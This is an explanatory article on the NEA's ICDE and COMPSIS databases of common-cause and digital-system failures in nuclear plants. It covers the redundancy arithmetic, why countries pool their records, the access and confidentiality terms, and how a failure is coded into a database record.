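# The NEA databases on common-cause failures and computer-system failures in nuclear plants (ICDE and COMPSIS)

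## Why redundant equipment fails together, and why countries pool the records

Through the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), nine countries pool confidential records of nuclear-plant failures in which one shared cause affects several pieces of backup equipment. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), hosts the project. From 2005 to 2011 the NEA also hosted COMPSIS (Computer-based Systems Important to Safety), which collected records of failures in digital instrumentation and control, meaning the computers, software and programmable hardware that measure plant conditions and control equipment. COMPSIS recorded about 80 events, according to the NEA's *Computer-based Systems Important to Safety (COMPSIS) Project*, and ICDE then took over its subject.

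### Redundancy and independence

Some of the most important equipment in a nuclear plant sits idle nearly all the time. The standard example is the emergency diesel generator, which must start and power the systems that keep the reactor safe if the plant loses its outside electricity supply. Any one generator may fail to start, so designers install more than the plant needs. Engineers call this redundancy, and they call each chain of equipment that can do the job alone a train.

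Suppose a plant has two trains, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, meaning that one train's failure does not make the other's more likely, the probabilities multiply, and both trains fail on 1 demand in 10,000. With a third train, all three fail on 1 demand in a million. By this arithmetic, a plant can build a very reliable system from less reliable machines by installing enough of them.

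But two trains in one plant often come from the same manufacturer, and they may also share a maintenance crew, a written maintenance procedure and a source of cooling water. The ICDE project reviewed severe diesel-generator failures and found that incorrect reassembly after maintenance or testing was a common error (summarised in NEA's *ICDE Project Report*, 2025). A crew that makes this error because the procedure is wrong will probably repeat it on the next generator.

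So let 5% of each train's failures come from causes that disable both trains. The plant can now lose both in two ways: the shared cause strikes, or each train happens to fail for reasons of its own on the same demand. Adding the two gives

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 ≈ 0.00059

or about 1 in 1,700, which is six times worse than the independent figure. The shared causes supply about 85% of that total, even though they account for only one in twenty of the failures that either train suffers. An operator who finds the first train dead should put the chance that the second is dead as well at about 6%, where independence would have said 1%.

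Adding a third train helps little. If the shared cause affects all three, the probability that they fail together is 0.0005 plus a term smaller than one in a million. The third train would make the system a hundred times more reliable if failures were independent, but it cuts the failure probability by only about 15%. Almost all of the remaining probability comes from the shared cause, and adding more copies of the same machine does not reduce it.

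The 5% is a round number chosen for illustration. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the current American estimate for motor-driven pumps, which is that 1.07% of failure events in a group of two take out both pumps. (Most of these writers work at Idaho National Laboratory or at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator.) A double failure counts as one event but appears in the history of both pumps, so shared failures make up about 2.1% of each pump's failures. With 2.1% in place of 5%, and still 1 failure in 100 demands, the joint probability is about 0.00031. The example therefore overstates the joint probability for this class of pump, but assuming independence would still understate it by a factor of three. Among pump failures with an environmental cause, such as debris or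 abnormal temperature, the share of events that take out both pumps rises to 3.47%.

Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure (CCF), meaning that two or more components failed at once, or within a short time, as the direct result of one shared cause. A CCF is complete if every redundant component in the group has failed, and partial if at least two have completely failed but not all of them. The term excludes dependences that an analyst can model explicitly. For example, if two pumps take their power from one switchboard, the wiring diagram shows the dependence, and the analyst can include the switchboard in the plant model. A CCF estimate has to cover the causes that no diagram shows, such as the wrong lubricant or a bad procedure. Ma and colleagues make this distinction for digital systems, where people sometimes use "common cause" for both kinds of failure.

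These estimates are used in probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which calculates accident frequency from the failure probabilities of a plant's parts. American writers call it probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The analyst starts with a disturbance, works out which combinations of equipment failures would turn it into an accident, and multiplies the frequency of the disturbance by the probability of each combination. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and gets its emergency power from the two trains in the example, independence implies a total loss of power once in 200,000 years. The 5% share implies one in about 34,000 years, which is roughly six times as often. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling these failures to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400).

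### Why one country's record is too thin

A PSA needs a number for failures that share a cause. Test benches probably can't supply it, because many of the causes lie in how people design, install and maintain equipment in a working plant. The number has to come from counting failures as they happen, and they don't happen often.

Turning a count into a rate also requires the exposure, the amount of operation during which a failure could have occurred. ICDE measures exposure by the observed population, a group of similar components that perform the same function in one system of one plant. The emergency diesel generators of one reactor would normally form one group, and observing one group for one year gives one group-year of exposure.

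Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, count 36 complete CCFs of diesel generators in 7,259 group-years, or about one per 200 group-years. A country with five groups of diesel generators, say one at each of five reactors, accumulates five group-years annually. It would therefore expect about one complete failure every 40 years, or one in an engineer's whole career.

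Forty years is an average, and the actual gaps between failures vary widely. If the failures arrive at random at a constant rate, this country has a 61% chance of seeing none in 20 years and a 37% chance of seeing none in 40. A record with no failures is therefore weak evidence about how prone the country's diesels are to complete CCFs. Even if they were twice as prone as the pooled average, the country would still have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none in 20 years.

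A single failure also leaves the rate very uncertain. On the same assumption, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 220 times the lower end, which makes the estimate useless for a PSA. The main reason to pool records is that more failures narrow this interval. With 36 failures, the upper end is about twice the lower, and the interval runs from one failure per 288 group-years to one per 146.

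The calculation somewhat overstates the case for pooling because it treats every diesel group in the pool as having the same underlying rate. Chatri and colleagues report significant statistical differences within some of the ICDE data sets. Plants differ in design and maintenance, and countries differ in which minor defects an operator must report. The uncertainty for any particular plant is therefore wider than the pooled interval, and an analyst who uses other countries' failures has to judge which of them could have happened in the analyst's own country.

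Complete CCFs are rarer in heat exchangers than in diesels. ICDE counts 4 in 16,997 group-years, so the country with five groups would wait about 850 years on average to see one. ICDE also collects milder events, in which a shared cause has impaired two or more components without necessarily disabling them, but these occur only about once per 100 group-years across all component types.

One might expect the United States, which has the largest reactor fleet in the world, to manage alone. For a while it more or less could. Ma and colleagues tabulate the American record, which covers all component types together:

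| Period | CCF events | Per year | Complete CCFs | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.5 |

Two complete CCFs in four years, across all component types in the database, provide very little data for estimates. The American method worsens the shortage because it uses a rolling 15-year window, so the earlier years, which had more events, keep dropping out. The next update will use data from 2011 to 2025. Ma and colleagues call the falling count one of the biggest problems for future estimates and suggest that the field may need a new method.

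*Finding practical solutions with feedback, collaboration for safety assessment database projects* (2026), NEA's account of a workshop held that May, reports that ICDE analyses also indicate a long-term fall in CCF rates. If the fall is real and not a result of changes in reporting, the average of one diesel failure per 200 group-years includes earlier decades when failures were more common. A country that began counting today should then probably expect to wait more than 40 years for such a failure.

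### The NEA, its safety committee and the joint project

Several countries had reached this conclusion by the early 1990s, but they could not simply exchange records because they did not yet agree on what the records should contain. NEA's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* dates the start of the effort to 1994, when an international working group formed to develop a common understanding of what a CCF is and how to collect data about it. The group drew up the project, and the NEA took it on.

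The NEA is an intergovernmental agency founded in 1958. It has 34 member countries, including Russia, which is suspended. Its members operate about 82% of the world's installed nuclear capacity, according to the agency's Director-General, Magwood (2026), in *Developing the Workforce of Tomorrow*. China participates as a non-member partner. Standing committees do much of the agency's technical work. In one of them, the Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI), specialists from member countries exchange technical information, review the state of knowledge on safety questions and promote joint research. ICDE's public reports appear in the CSNI's series.

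ICDE is a "joint project", which the NEA treats as separate from its committees' own programme. NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects* explains that countries interested in a particular safety question agree to share the cost of working on it, and other countries need not join. Most joint projects run experiments, such as those on nuclear fuel or the spread of fire, while a few maintain a shared database of operating experience. Countries have completed close to 60 joint projects. ICDE's common budget is small, at €155,000 a year in the present phase, because it covers only the central work. Each participant pays to find, describe and submit its own failures.

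According to the ICDE Project's *Project introduction*, the CSNI approved ICDE in 1997 and formal operation began in 1998, though the NEA counts the first phase from August 1994. The participants have renewed the project in phases of three to four years. The ninth phase runs from January 2023 through December 2026, with Canada, Czechia, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States as members.

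Those nine countries operate 202 reactor units, about 48% of the world's total, according to Chatri and colleagues. The NEA's summary of the eighth phase gave 282 units and 63%. Membership has shrunk. Korea and Spain took part in the seventh phase but not the eighth, and the Netherlands took part in the eighth but not the ninth. But the Netherlands has only one power reactor, so its absence explains little of the difference, and the two counts are probably not comparable. The older count includes 23 pressurised heavy-water reactors, more than Canada operates, and no other eighth-phase member ran that type, so it may still have included Korea. About half of the world's reactors are now outside the pool, and participants at the May 2026 workshop recognised incomplete participation as a potential source of bias in the NEA databases.

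A tenth phase would run from January 2027 to December 2030. In late August 2026, the NEA still described it as "under preparation" and had not announced a signed agreement.

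## The agreements: who contributes, who may see the data, and what is published

ICDE's members run the project under a legal agreement, called the terms and conditions, which they renew for each phase. ICDE keeps its agreements in a part of its website that only people working on the project can open, though it repeats some of the clauses in its public introduction.

The full terms of two of ICDE's sister projects are public. The NEA's report on the first three years of COMPSIS includes that project's terms for 2008–2010. The NEA's *OECD Component Operational Experience, Degradation and Ageing Programme (CODAP)* (2015) gives the 2015–2017 terms of CODAP, a database on how pipes and other metal parts degrade with age. The COMPSIS terms are probably close to ICDE's, since the two projects have nearly identical clauses on admitting new members and both open their databases to members whose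 data have "comparable coverage". CODAP has a looser access rule, so its terms are weaker evidence of what ICDE's members have signed.

### From the plant to the public report

In one diesel failure recorded in ICDE, sandblasting outside a generator building polluted the air supply and scored the cylinder sleeves, and the whole group of generators failed. A record like this starts with the company that runs the plant, which has its own maintenance files and must report certain events to its regulator.

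Reports to the regulator are often public, but according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Summary of Phase VII of the International Common-Cause Data Exchange Project* (2019), ICDE members have to collect and code their data in more detail than these reports contain. Someone therefore has to consult the maintenance files, which are normally proprietary.

That job falls to the National Coordinator, who submits a country's data and represents it in the project. In most countries the regulator takes this role. Kreuser and Johanson (2017), in *Recent Insights from the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange Project*, explain that regulators often delegate the work to another organisation because it depends on access to plant maintenance data. (Both write as insiders, since Kreuser worked for GRS, the expert organisation that represents Germany, and Johanson for the company that runs the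 database.) Before a record leaves the country, the coordinator or the delegated organisation selects the events that qualify and describes them in the project's common format. The work can also include translation, since engineers usually describe a failure in their own language. Under the CODAP terms, every submission must be in English.

The record then goes to the Operating Agent, the contractor that runs the database and checks submissions against the coding guidelines. AFRY, a Swedish engineering consultancy, has done this for ICDE from the beginning, under several company names. AFRY also verifies the content of each record with the coordinator who sent it, and is not supposed to rewrite a record on its own authority. NEA describes the event data as fixed unless the responsible coordinator reviews them.

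In COMPSIS, a data provider submitted a record through a website, and the Operating Agent verified it. The Agent released the record to members only after the provider had approved the result. This process could be slow, and NEA reported that 35 of the 40 records in the database were still incomplete after three years. The provider could conceal the plant's identity by choosing an "anonymous plant" option. Each record also included the name of a contact whom other members could ask for details.

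Once AFRY has accepted a record, other members who meet the access rule described below can read it and use it in their own safety assessments without asking permission. The National Coordinators also form the Management Board (until recently called the Steering Group), which meets twice a year. The board approves the budget, supervises AFRY and decides what becomes public. When it has enough records on a subject, it appoints a lead person to write a report and helps to review the draft. A working group on operating experience then reviews the draft, followed by the CSNI, the NEA's safety committee, before the NEA publishes it.

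To comply with the ICDE terms, NEA removes most details of an event before publication, including plant names, system codes and dates. The published account of the sandblasting event has three sentences, covering the polluted air, the damage, and the suggestion that pressure instruments could have prevented it. A reader cannot tell which country it happened in, when it happened or how many generators the plant had.

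### Access by completeness

A member country receives only the part of the database that corresponds to its own submissions, which must be complete. Paying the fee alone does not entitle it to any data. In an example from Chatri and colleagues, a country that submits all its experience with emergency diesel generators from 1990 to 2010 can read every member's diesel records for those years, however few plants it has or failures it has seen.

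The rule applies separately to each component type and period. A country that has coded data for its diesel generators but not its batteries can see other members' data only for diesel generators. If its diesel data begin in 2000, it cannot see other members' diesel records from the 1990s. The Nuclear Energy Agency defines comparable coverage as the same component types and the same observation periods.

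This favors small countries. While both countries were members, the Netherlands could in principle read the diesel history of the whole American fleet in exchange for the history of one reactor. A rule based on the volume of data contributed would damage the statistics, although it would seem fairer to the Americans.

To see why, suppose ten countries each have five groups of diesels and observe them for 20 years. At the pooled rate of one complete CCF per 200 group-years, each country would have an average of half a failure, and about six of the ten would have none. If access depended on the number of failures submitted, and those six stayed out because they had none to submit, the pool would still contain all of the failures, about five, but only about 400 of the 1,000 group-years. The estimated failure rate would then be two and a half times too high. The estimate needs the years without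 failures as well as the failures, and the completeness rule gives a country full credit for those years.

The rule also removes one reason to pad a submission, since extra events bring no benefit. It does less to prevent omissions. AFRY can check the records it receives, but it has no obvious way to notice one that a country never sent. Neither the COMPSIS terms nor the CODAP terms give anyone the right to inspect a member's plant records, though COMPSIS members could audit their Operating Agent. If ICDE's terms are similar, members must largely take a country's word that its submission is complete. A country that left out an embarrassing failure would keep its access and make the pooled failure rate look slightly lower than it is.

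The other projects applied the principle more loosely. COMPSIS adopted the "comparable coverage" test but let its board decide what counted. In CODAP, a newcomer had to contribute some data before it got full access, and the board set the minimum case by case. After that, all contributors had equal access. Such a minimum is easier to meet than a requirement for complete data, but it doesn't ensure that the denominator of a failure rate is right.

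### What membership costs

ICDE's budget of €155,000 a year pays for the Operating Agent and the NEA's secretariat. If the nine member countries share it equally, each pays about €17,000 a year. COMPSIS planned for equal shares, but ICDE does not publish how its members divide the cost.

| | COMPSIS, 2008–2010 | CODAP, 2015–2017 | ICDE, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fee per participant | €10,000 | €5,000 | about €17,000, if equal |
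| Entry fee for a newcomer | €30,000 with a vote, €10,000 without | €20,000 | in an unpublished appendix |

The entry fees make it expensive to wait while others build the database. Under the Nuclear Energy Agency's CODAP terms, a founding member paid €15,000 for a three-year term, and a country that joined partway through owed the same €15,000 plus a €20,000 entry fee. The board could waive this. In COMPSIS, countries that paid the lower fee became associate members, which contributed data but had no vote. ICDE has the same two classes, and all existing members must consent before a country can join as either.

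None of these sums is large for a national regulator. For comparison, NEA News in 2011 listed an experimental NEA project on how iodine behaves inside a reactor containment at €0.9 million, and a small database on cable ageing at €40,000 a year. According to Kreuser and Johanson, the work that members do at home generally costs much more than the Operating Agent.

This may partly explain why members have been sending less. In 2019 the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) reported a significant decline in submissions and called it a great challenge for the project. The decline seems to have continued. Members added 258 events between 2018 and 2022, according to the NEA. The total then rose by 129, from 2,068 in February 2022 to the 2,197 that Chatri and colleagues give in 2026.

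Some of this decline probably reflects fewer failures, but the access rule may also give members less reason to contribute than it did in the 1990s. The two explanations are hard to separate from outside. A new member that coded 20 years of diesel experience got 20 years of every other member's data in return. An established member that has already used those records in its own assessments loses only the newest years if it stops coding, and those years contain the fewest events.

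### What members may do with each other's records

ICDE sorts its material into three levels of confidentiality. Anyone can read the published reports. The working documents, which include agreements, procedures and internal guides, are password-protected and open only to the Steering Group and other authorised people in the member countries. The event database is proprietary and open only to organisations mentioned in the terms and conditions. The board can make a working document public, and it has done so with the general coding guidelines, which explain how members fill in a record. NEA offers the April 2026 edition of the guidelines for download.

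The terms that govern ICDE's third level are among the documents held at its second level. The terms of CODAP, a sister project, are the best public guide to how such a level works, though they may differ in detail from ICDE's.

Each National Coordinator in CODAP is responsible for protecting the proprietary rights in the data it submits. The data are on a secure, password-protected server at the NEA's headquarters in Paris, and only participants can open them. A country can publish its own records whenever it likes, but it cannot lift the restriction on another country's records.

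A coordinator that takes another member's data out of the database must mark them "Confidential-CODAP Project". It may share them without the board's consent only within its own organisation and with organisations in the same country that have contributed data to CODAP. To share them with anyone else, the coordinator must first get the board's consent, and the recipient must then sign a non-disclosure agreement.

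A CODAP member should notify the board before publishing a paper on the data, but the terms do not explicitly let the board veto it. COMPSIS was stricter, since its board had to approve any publication that discussed the project's data or findings. In practice the difference may be small, because a CODAP author still could not publish another member's confidential records.

A CODAP member could withdraw by giving three months' notice before the start of a financial year, but it got no money back. Its data stayed in the database under the same protection, so the pool did not lose a member's history when that member left. The rules on passwords and marking still bound the former member unless the board unanimously released it. COMPSIS had equivalent clauses, and its Operating Agent's duty of secrecy also outlasted the agreement.

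This clause benefits the remaining members considerably. If a departing country could delete its records, every estimate that drew on them would lose part of its numerator and denominator, and no one could reproduce older results. If ICDE's terms match those of its sister projects, the past records of Korea, Spain and the Netherlands are still in the pool, although these countries add no new ones. A country considering joining might see the clause less favourably, because it cannot take back what it submits and appears to lose its own access when it leaves.

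### The objection to secrecy

Outsiders cannot check ICDE's analyses, which is a serious limitation for a project whose results inform judgments about reactor safety. For example, the NEA reports that almost 60% of complete CCFs involve human failure. To test that figure, a researcher would need to read the event descriptions and classify them independently. This would be worth doing because the classification takes judgment. The NEA tells analysts to assign a code even where the description is sparse, and to remember that more detail might have led to a different one.

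The published totals help only a little. Chatri and colleagues give the number of events, the number of complete and partial CCFs, and the group-years for each component type. Anyone can calculate an average rate from these figures, but a safety assessment also requires the number of components that failed in each event, the number in the group, and some indication of how much plants differ, none of which the totals include. Reviews by the working group and the CSNI do not make up for this. The NEA calls these reviews external, but both bodies belong to the NEA, and the CSNI draws its members from much the same national organisations that run ICDE.

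NEA states that the confidentiality of the data "is a prerequisite of operating the project", and that the project's reports are not meant to give direct access to raw data. Kreuser and Johanson explain that confidentiality is necessary because the coordinators depend on the operators' own maintenance files. An operator has little to gain from letting competitors, journalists or litigants read about its mistakes, and removing the plant's name would not always protect it. A country with a handful of reactors has so few complete common-cause failures that a date and a system code could be enough to identify the plant.

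Nobody has run an open version of ICDE, so there is no direct evidence on whether contributors would leave. The public incident reports contain what operators disclose when they know that anyone can read it, and ICDE's members found that they had too little detail to work with. An open ICDE would probably receive similar reports.

This argument against publishing the records does not rule out letting some outsiders check the work in confidence. Under the CODAP terms, the board can already consent to disclosure and the recipient can sign a non-disclosure agreement. An independent team could then reclassify a sample of events and publish only how often it agreed with the original codes. Some checking already happens within the membership, because each country with access is free to analyse the same records. But those analysts work for the organisations that supplied the records, and they probably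 share many of the same assumptions about how to interpret them.

### The delay before publication

Outsiders also wait a long time for the reports. According to Chatri and colleagues, a new component type takes 1.5 to 2 years to go from the first draft of a coding guideline to the start of the data exchange. During that time, the members comment on the draft, test it on a small collection of data and approve it. Publishing the final report takes another 2 to 4 years, so the public sees the first results 3.5 to 6 years after work begins.

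In 2017 Kreuser and Johanson gave the second stage as 2 to 3 years, but they counted to the report's approval, while the newer figure counts to its publication. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the project has slowed down. Publication can come long after approval. The CSNI approved the summary of ICDE's eighth phase in December 2022, and the NEA published it in June 2025, when the ninth phase was more than half over.

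The failures in a report are older still. The updated diesel report came out in 2018 and covers events from 1977 to 2012, so the most recent failure in it was about six years old. This delay mainly affects plants in non-member countries, which can learn of ICDE's findings only from the published reports. Members can read new records as soon as the exchange takes place.

The project has taken longer than its usual schedule with fans, which circulate air through safety-related buildings, including the emergency diesel rooms. By June 2016 the members had completed a first round of data collection and the database held 32 fan events. Ten years later it holds 33, and Chatri and colleagues do not list fans among the component types with a public report. A shortage of records is unlikely to fully explain the delay, since the project published its first battery report with 50 events and its heat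 exchanger report with 46.

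## How a failure becomes a database record

A country that contributes data on its diesel generators to ICDE fills in two kinds of record. A population record describes one group of generators and how long the country has observed it. An event record describes one occasion when a shared cause damaged generators in that group. ICDE averages about one event per 100 group-years, and at that rate roughly nine groups in ten would go a decade without an event record.

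The project's general coding guidelines cover both. The October 2011 edition, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency published in 2012 as *International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) General Coding Guidelines*, explains every field with examples. Individual codes may have changed by the April 2026 edition, but the central definitions seem stable, because Chatri and colleagues, who cite that edition, define an ICDE event and an observed population in almost the same words.

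### The population record

The National Coordinator starts by defining the observed population, for example the four emergency diesel generators of one reactor, and gives its size and manufacturer. Groups of pumps typically have two to twelve members, and most have two to four. The members should be similar enough for one failure mechanism to affect them all, and the coordinator must describe any differences.

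The coordinator defines the group before anything goes wrong, which matters because a group defined only because something failed has no obvious count of failure-free years. Under the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE General Coding Guidelines* (2004), analysts did this for pumps and diesels, but for practical reasons they defined the group event by event for motor-operated valves. The 2011 edition distinguishes the observed population, which is the standing group, from the "exposed population", which is the part of that group that a particular cause could have affected.

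The coordinator also has to define each component's boundary. A pump in ICDE includes its motor, circuit breaker, power leads and local protective devices. It includes the control circuit that starts and stops the pump only if that circuit controls nothing else. If a shared control circuit fails and two pumps don't start, ICDE does not count this as a pump failure. Chatri and colleagues warn PSA analysts to check that their boundaries match ICDE's, and to discard any ICDE event that falls outside their boundaries.

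The next entry is the test interval, the number of days between two tests of the same component. The coordinator also notes whether the plant tests the whole group together or staggers the tests. A standby generator can break without anyone noticing until the next test, so the interval limits how long a failure can stay hidden. Analysts later use the interval to judge whether two failures overlapped.

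The rest of the record is statistical and gives the first and last day of observation and the number of independent failures, counted separately for each failure mode, such as failing to start or failing to run once started. The coordinator has to apply the same criteria to independent failures as to shared ones. Otherwise, a country that counted shared failures more generously than independent ones would make shared causes look more important than they are.

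A coordinator who lacks an actual count of independent failures can, under the guidelines, enter an average from similar plants or an estimate from a generic failure rate. Suppose a plant tests each of four generators every 28 days for ten years, and the generic probability of failing to start is 0.5% per test (an invented figure). Over about 520 tests, the estimate is 2.6 independent failures. The coordinator would enter 2.6 whether the plant's generators actually failed to start ten times or never. The coordinator has to flag which method produced the figure, so an analyst can tell whether it is an actual count.

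Whenever a country adds years of observation, it must also update the independent failures, because adding the years alone would make the equipment look more reliable than it was.

### What counts as an event

ICDE formally defines an event as an impairment of two or more components that exists over a "relevant time interval" and results directly from a shared cause. The definition covers milder damage as well as CCFs.

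The analyst describes the condition of each exposed component with one of four codes:

| Code | Condition | Example from pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Will not perform its function | The pump cannot start |
| Degraded | Can do most of its job, but parts of it are impaired | High bearing temperatures make a breakdown more likely while the pump is needed |
| Incipient | Can do its job, but has a defect that would lead to degradation | A leak in the packing could become significant |
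| Working | Meets its specification | |

Chatri and colleagues count 2,197 events in the database, of which 173 are complete CCFs and 267 are partial. The other 1,757, or 80%, are milder cases in which at most one component had failed completely.

One reason to collect these milder events is that they are much more common. A country that looked only at complete CCFs would have about one-thirteenth as many events to learn from. A worn part found in three pumps during an inspection can reveal the same weakness as three failed pumps, before the pumps fail. The milder events also contribute to estimates of failure probabilities, but with less weight, because nobody can be sure that a particular leak would have grown into a failure.

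The relevant time interval is two inspection periods for the kind of impairment in question, so the limit for a generator tested every 28 days is 56 days. If the analyst doesn't know the inspection period, the interval is a scheduled outage period. The rule excludes a second failure if the second component had passed at least two suitable tests after the plant found the first failure. Those tests are evidence that the two components were not out of action at the same time, which matters when the plant needs one of them to work.

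Analysts should judge whether impairments were simultaneous by when they began, if that is known. In one of the guidelines' examples, workers left temporary flow strainers in several pipes while commissioning a plant, and staff found them in successive refuelling outages a year apart. The analyst should treat these impairments as simultaneous because the errors all happened at commissioning.

### The event record

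The record begins with facts and then moves to interpretation. The facts include the dates, the failure mode, the number of components exposed and a narrative. The narrative should cover how staff discovered the problem, the state of the reactor, the damage they found, how long the equipment had been out of action and their response. The analyst also enters how staff detected the state of each component. The options include a routine test, maintenance, a control-room alarm, a walk around the plant and a real demand on the equipment.

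Even choosing the failure mode can require some thought. A pump that loses its lubrication will usually start and then seize, so the analyst codes a failure to run. If the pump's protection system detects the missing oil and blocks the start, the analyst codes the same loss of lubrication as a failure to start.

The interpretive part explains why several components were affected together and has separate fields for the root cause and the coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic reason a component failed. The coupling factor is the shared condition that exposed all the components to that cause. Suppose the bearings wear out in three pumps because the plant postponed maintenance on all three. An analyst could code the root cause as internal to the component, since that category includes wear, and the coupling factor as the shared maintenance schedule.

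The 2011 guidelines have nine root-cause codes. They cover internal faults, design and manufacture, abnormal environmental stress, the state of another component, human actions, inadequate procedures, other maintenance problems, "other" and "unknown". A failure that results from a mechanic not following a correct procedure is coded under human actions, while one that results from following an incorrect procedure is coded as an inadequate procedure.

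Coupling factors fall into three groups. Hardware factors are a shared design, system layout or manufacturing defect. Operational factors include a shared maintenance schedule, written procedures and staff. Environmental factors are shared conditions inside the equipment, such as an overheated fluid, or outside it, such as an overheated room.

Two further codes record how closely the impairments belong together. The shared-cause factor expresses the analyst's confidence that they have the same cause, and the examples from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency show how the levels differ:

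- High: three check valves in a steam line failed to open. All had similar internal damage, because oscillations in the steam flow had hammered their discs against the seats.
- Medium: two check valves were binding. The explanation for one was wear and for the other misalignment, but an investigation found that the repair instructions were inadequate. Misalignment may have caused the wear, or two engineers may simply have described the same problem differently.
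- Low: one pump had water in its oil because of a loose fitting, and another leaked because of a missing ferrule, a small ring used in pipe fittings. The link is a suspicion that the plant trained its staff badly on water connections.

There is also a "no" code for clearly different causes, but such cases rarely enter the database.

The time factor measures how close together the impairments were. For a standby machine that fails to start, it is high if the plant found both impairments within one test interval, medium if they were at least one interval apart but within two, and low if they were two intervals apart. For failures to run, the analyst instead compares the gap with the mission time, which is how long the PSA requires the machine to run. Only running hours count for standby equipment, so two diesels that each run for an hour a month could fail several weeks apart and still be treated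 as nearly simultaneous.

Mission times and test rules differ between plants, so the guidelines warn that a PSA analyst may need to reassess the time factor. Finally, the record includes the corrective action, such as changing the design, separating the components, staggering the tests or adding a different type of equipment.

### Naming the failure mechanism

The codes leave out so much detail about an event that an analyst could lose sight of what happened. "Inadequate procedure" might describe a wrong valve position, an incorrect calibration or a bad lubricant. ICDE therefore has a separate step in which analysts classify events under failure-analysis guidelines. NEA describes data collection and analysis as clearly separate.

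In the project's current study of ageing, this step includes describing the failure mechanism. Chatri and colleagues define this as a history of the events and influences that led to the failure, preferably in one sentence. For the sandblasting event, one sentence could name the dirty air and the damage it did. An engineer at another plant could act on that more easily than on a code for environmental stress.

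Analysts in the ageing study also label interesting categories of event. One record can have several labels, which let users search the database for features that nobody thought of when the country submitted the event. This later analysis can address one question in detail because, unlike the original coding, it doesn't have to fit every component and country.

### One event from start to finish

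This event is invented because the published accounts leave out most of the details an analyst needs. A plant has four emergency diesel generators from one manufacturer. It tests each every 28 days and staggers the tests, with one each week.

In January, mechanics service the valves that admit compressed air to start the engines. A new written procedure specifies a grease that slowly hardens. On 3 March generator 1 fails to start in its scheduled test, and the plant treats this as an isolated fault. On 10 March generator 2 also fails to start. The staff find hardened grease in both valves and immediately test the other two generators. Generator 3 starts sluggishly, but within the time the plant's safety analysis allows. Generator 4 starts normally because its mechanic had used an old tin of the correct grease left in the workshop. The plant cleans the three affected valves and corrects the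 procedure.

The analyst could code the event like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exposed population | 4 generators |
| Failure mode | Failure to start |
| Impairment, generators 1 to 4 | Complete, complete, degraded, working |
| Detection, generators 1 to 4 | Scheduled test, scheduled test, unscheduled test, unscheduled test |
| Maximum latent time, generators 1 and 2 | 28 days each, back to the previous test |
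| Shared-cause factor | High |
| Time factor | High |
| Root cause | Inadequate procedure |
| Coupling factor | Maintenance procedure |
| Corrective action | Administrative or procedure control |

This is a partial CCF because two generators failed completely and two did not. In the failure-analysis step, the mechanism might read "The procedure specified an unsuitable grease, which hardened and stopped the starting-air valves from opening." The two failures belong to this event, so the coordinator leaves them out of the count of independent failures.

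The exposed population is the easiest entry to dispute. The faulty procedure applied to all four generators, but only three received the wrong grease. An analyst who treats the grease as the cause might enter three, making the event two failures out of three. If the mechanics had serviced only generators 1 and 2 before the failures, the exposed population would arguably be two, both of which failed. That would count as a complete CCF under the 2011 definition, even though half of the plant's generators would still have started.

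The time factor can change as well. If generator 2 had passed its test on 10 March and failed on 7 April, the failures would be 35 days apart and the time factor would be medium. Another analyst might point to the strainers and argue that the real error happened in January, when the mechanics used the wrong grease on both machines, which would make the factor high again. I think most engineers would favour medium, because generator 2 worked on 10 March, whereas the strainers were in the pipes all along.

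The plant's response also affects the record. If the staff had replaced the valve on generator 4 as a precaution, the analyst would code that generator as incipient, because the guidelines apply this code to parts that a plant replaces after failures in parallel equipment. A plant that replaced the valve would therefore have a slightly worse record than one that didn't, even if their generators were in the same condition.

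### Where the coding breaks down

Countries use different criteria to collect and interpret failures, and Johanson lists this among the obstacles that ICDE's founders wanted to overcome. The project addresses it mainly through guidelines for each component type, which set common rules for what to include. For pumps, a coordinator must enter every actual failure, even if the original report treats it as invalid. A pump does not count if the plant declares it inoperable only because someone missed a test date, or if it does not meet earthquake criteria but has not actually failed.

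These rules probably work better for breakdowns than for small defects. A pump that won't start generates paperwork everywhere, but a leaking seal may be recorded only in a maintenance file, and the coordinator can't code it unless someone has checked there. So I would trust comparisons between countries more for complete failures than for incipient ones.

Every participant must also submit a completeness statement, a formal declaration that it has reported all qualifying events for a component type and period. With this statement, an analyst who sees a group with ten years of observation and no events can tell that the country looked for events and found none, rather than wondering whether it looked at all.

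Chatri and colleagues conclude from this requirement that the data "may be expected to be complete and accurate". Expecting completeness is reasonable if members are conscientious. But a country can submit every event it knows of and still code some wrongly, so the statement is not much evidence of accuracy.

Thin narratives cause a different problem, because the guidelines tell analysts to assume the worse case when information is missing. If the description of a component's condition is vague, they should code a complete failure. If the report doesn't mention the causes of several impairments, they should set the shared-cause factor to high and lower it only with some evidence that the causes differed. Two pumps that failed in the same month for unrecorded reasons would therefore go into the database as a CCF with a high shared-cause factor.

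Erring in this direction is sensible for a safety assessment, but it means that poor records tend to raise estimates of CCF. A country that writes careful reports may therefore appear to have fewer shared failures than one that doesn't. Missing events lower the estimates, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

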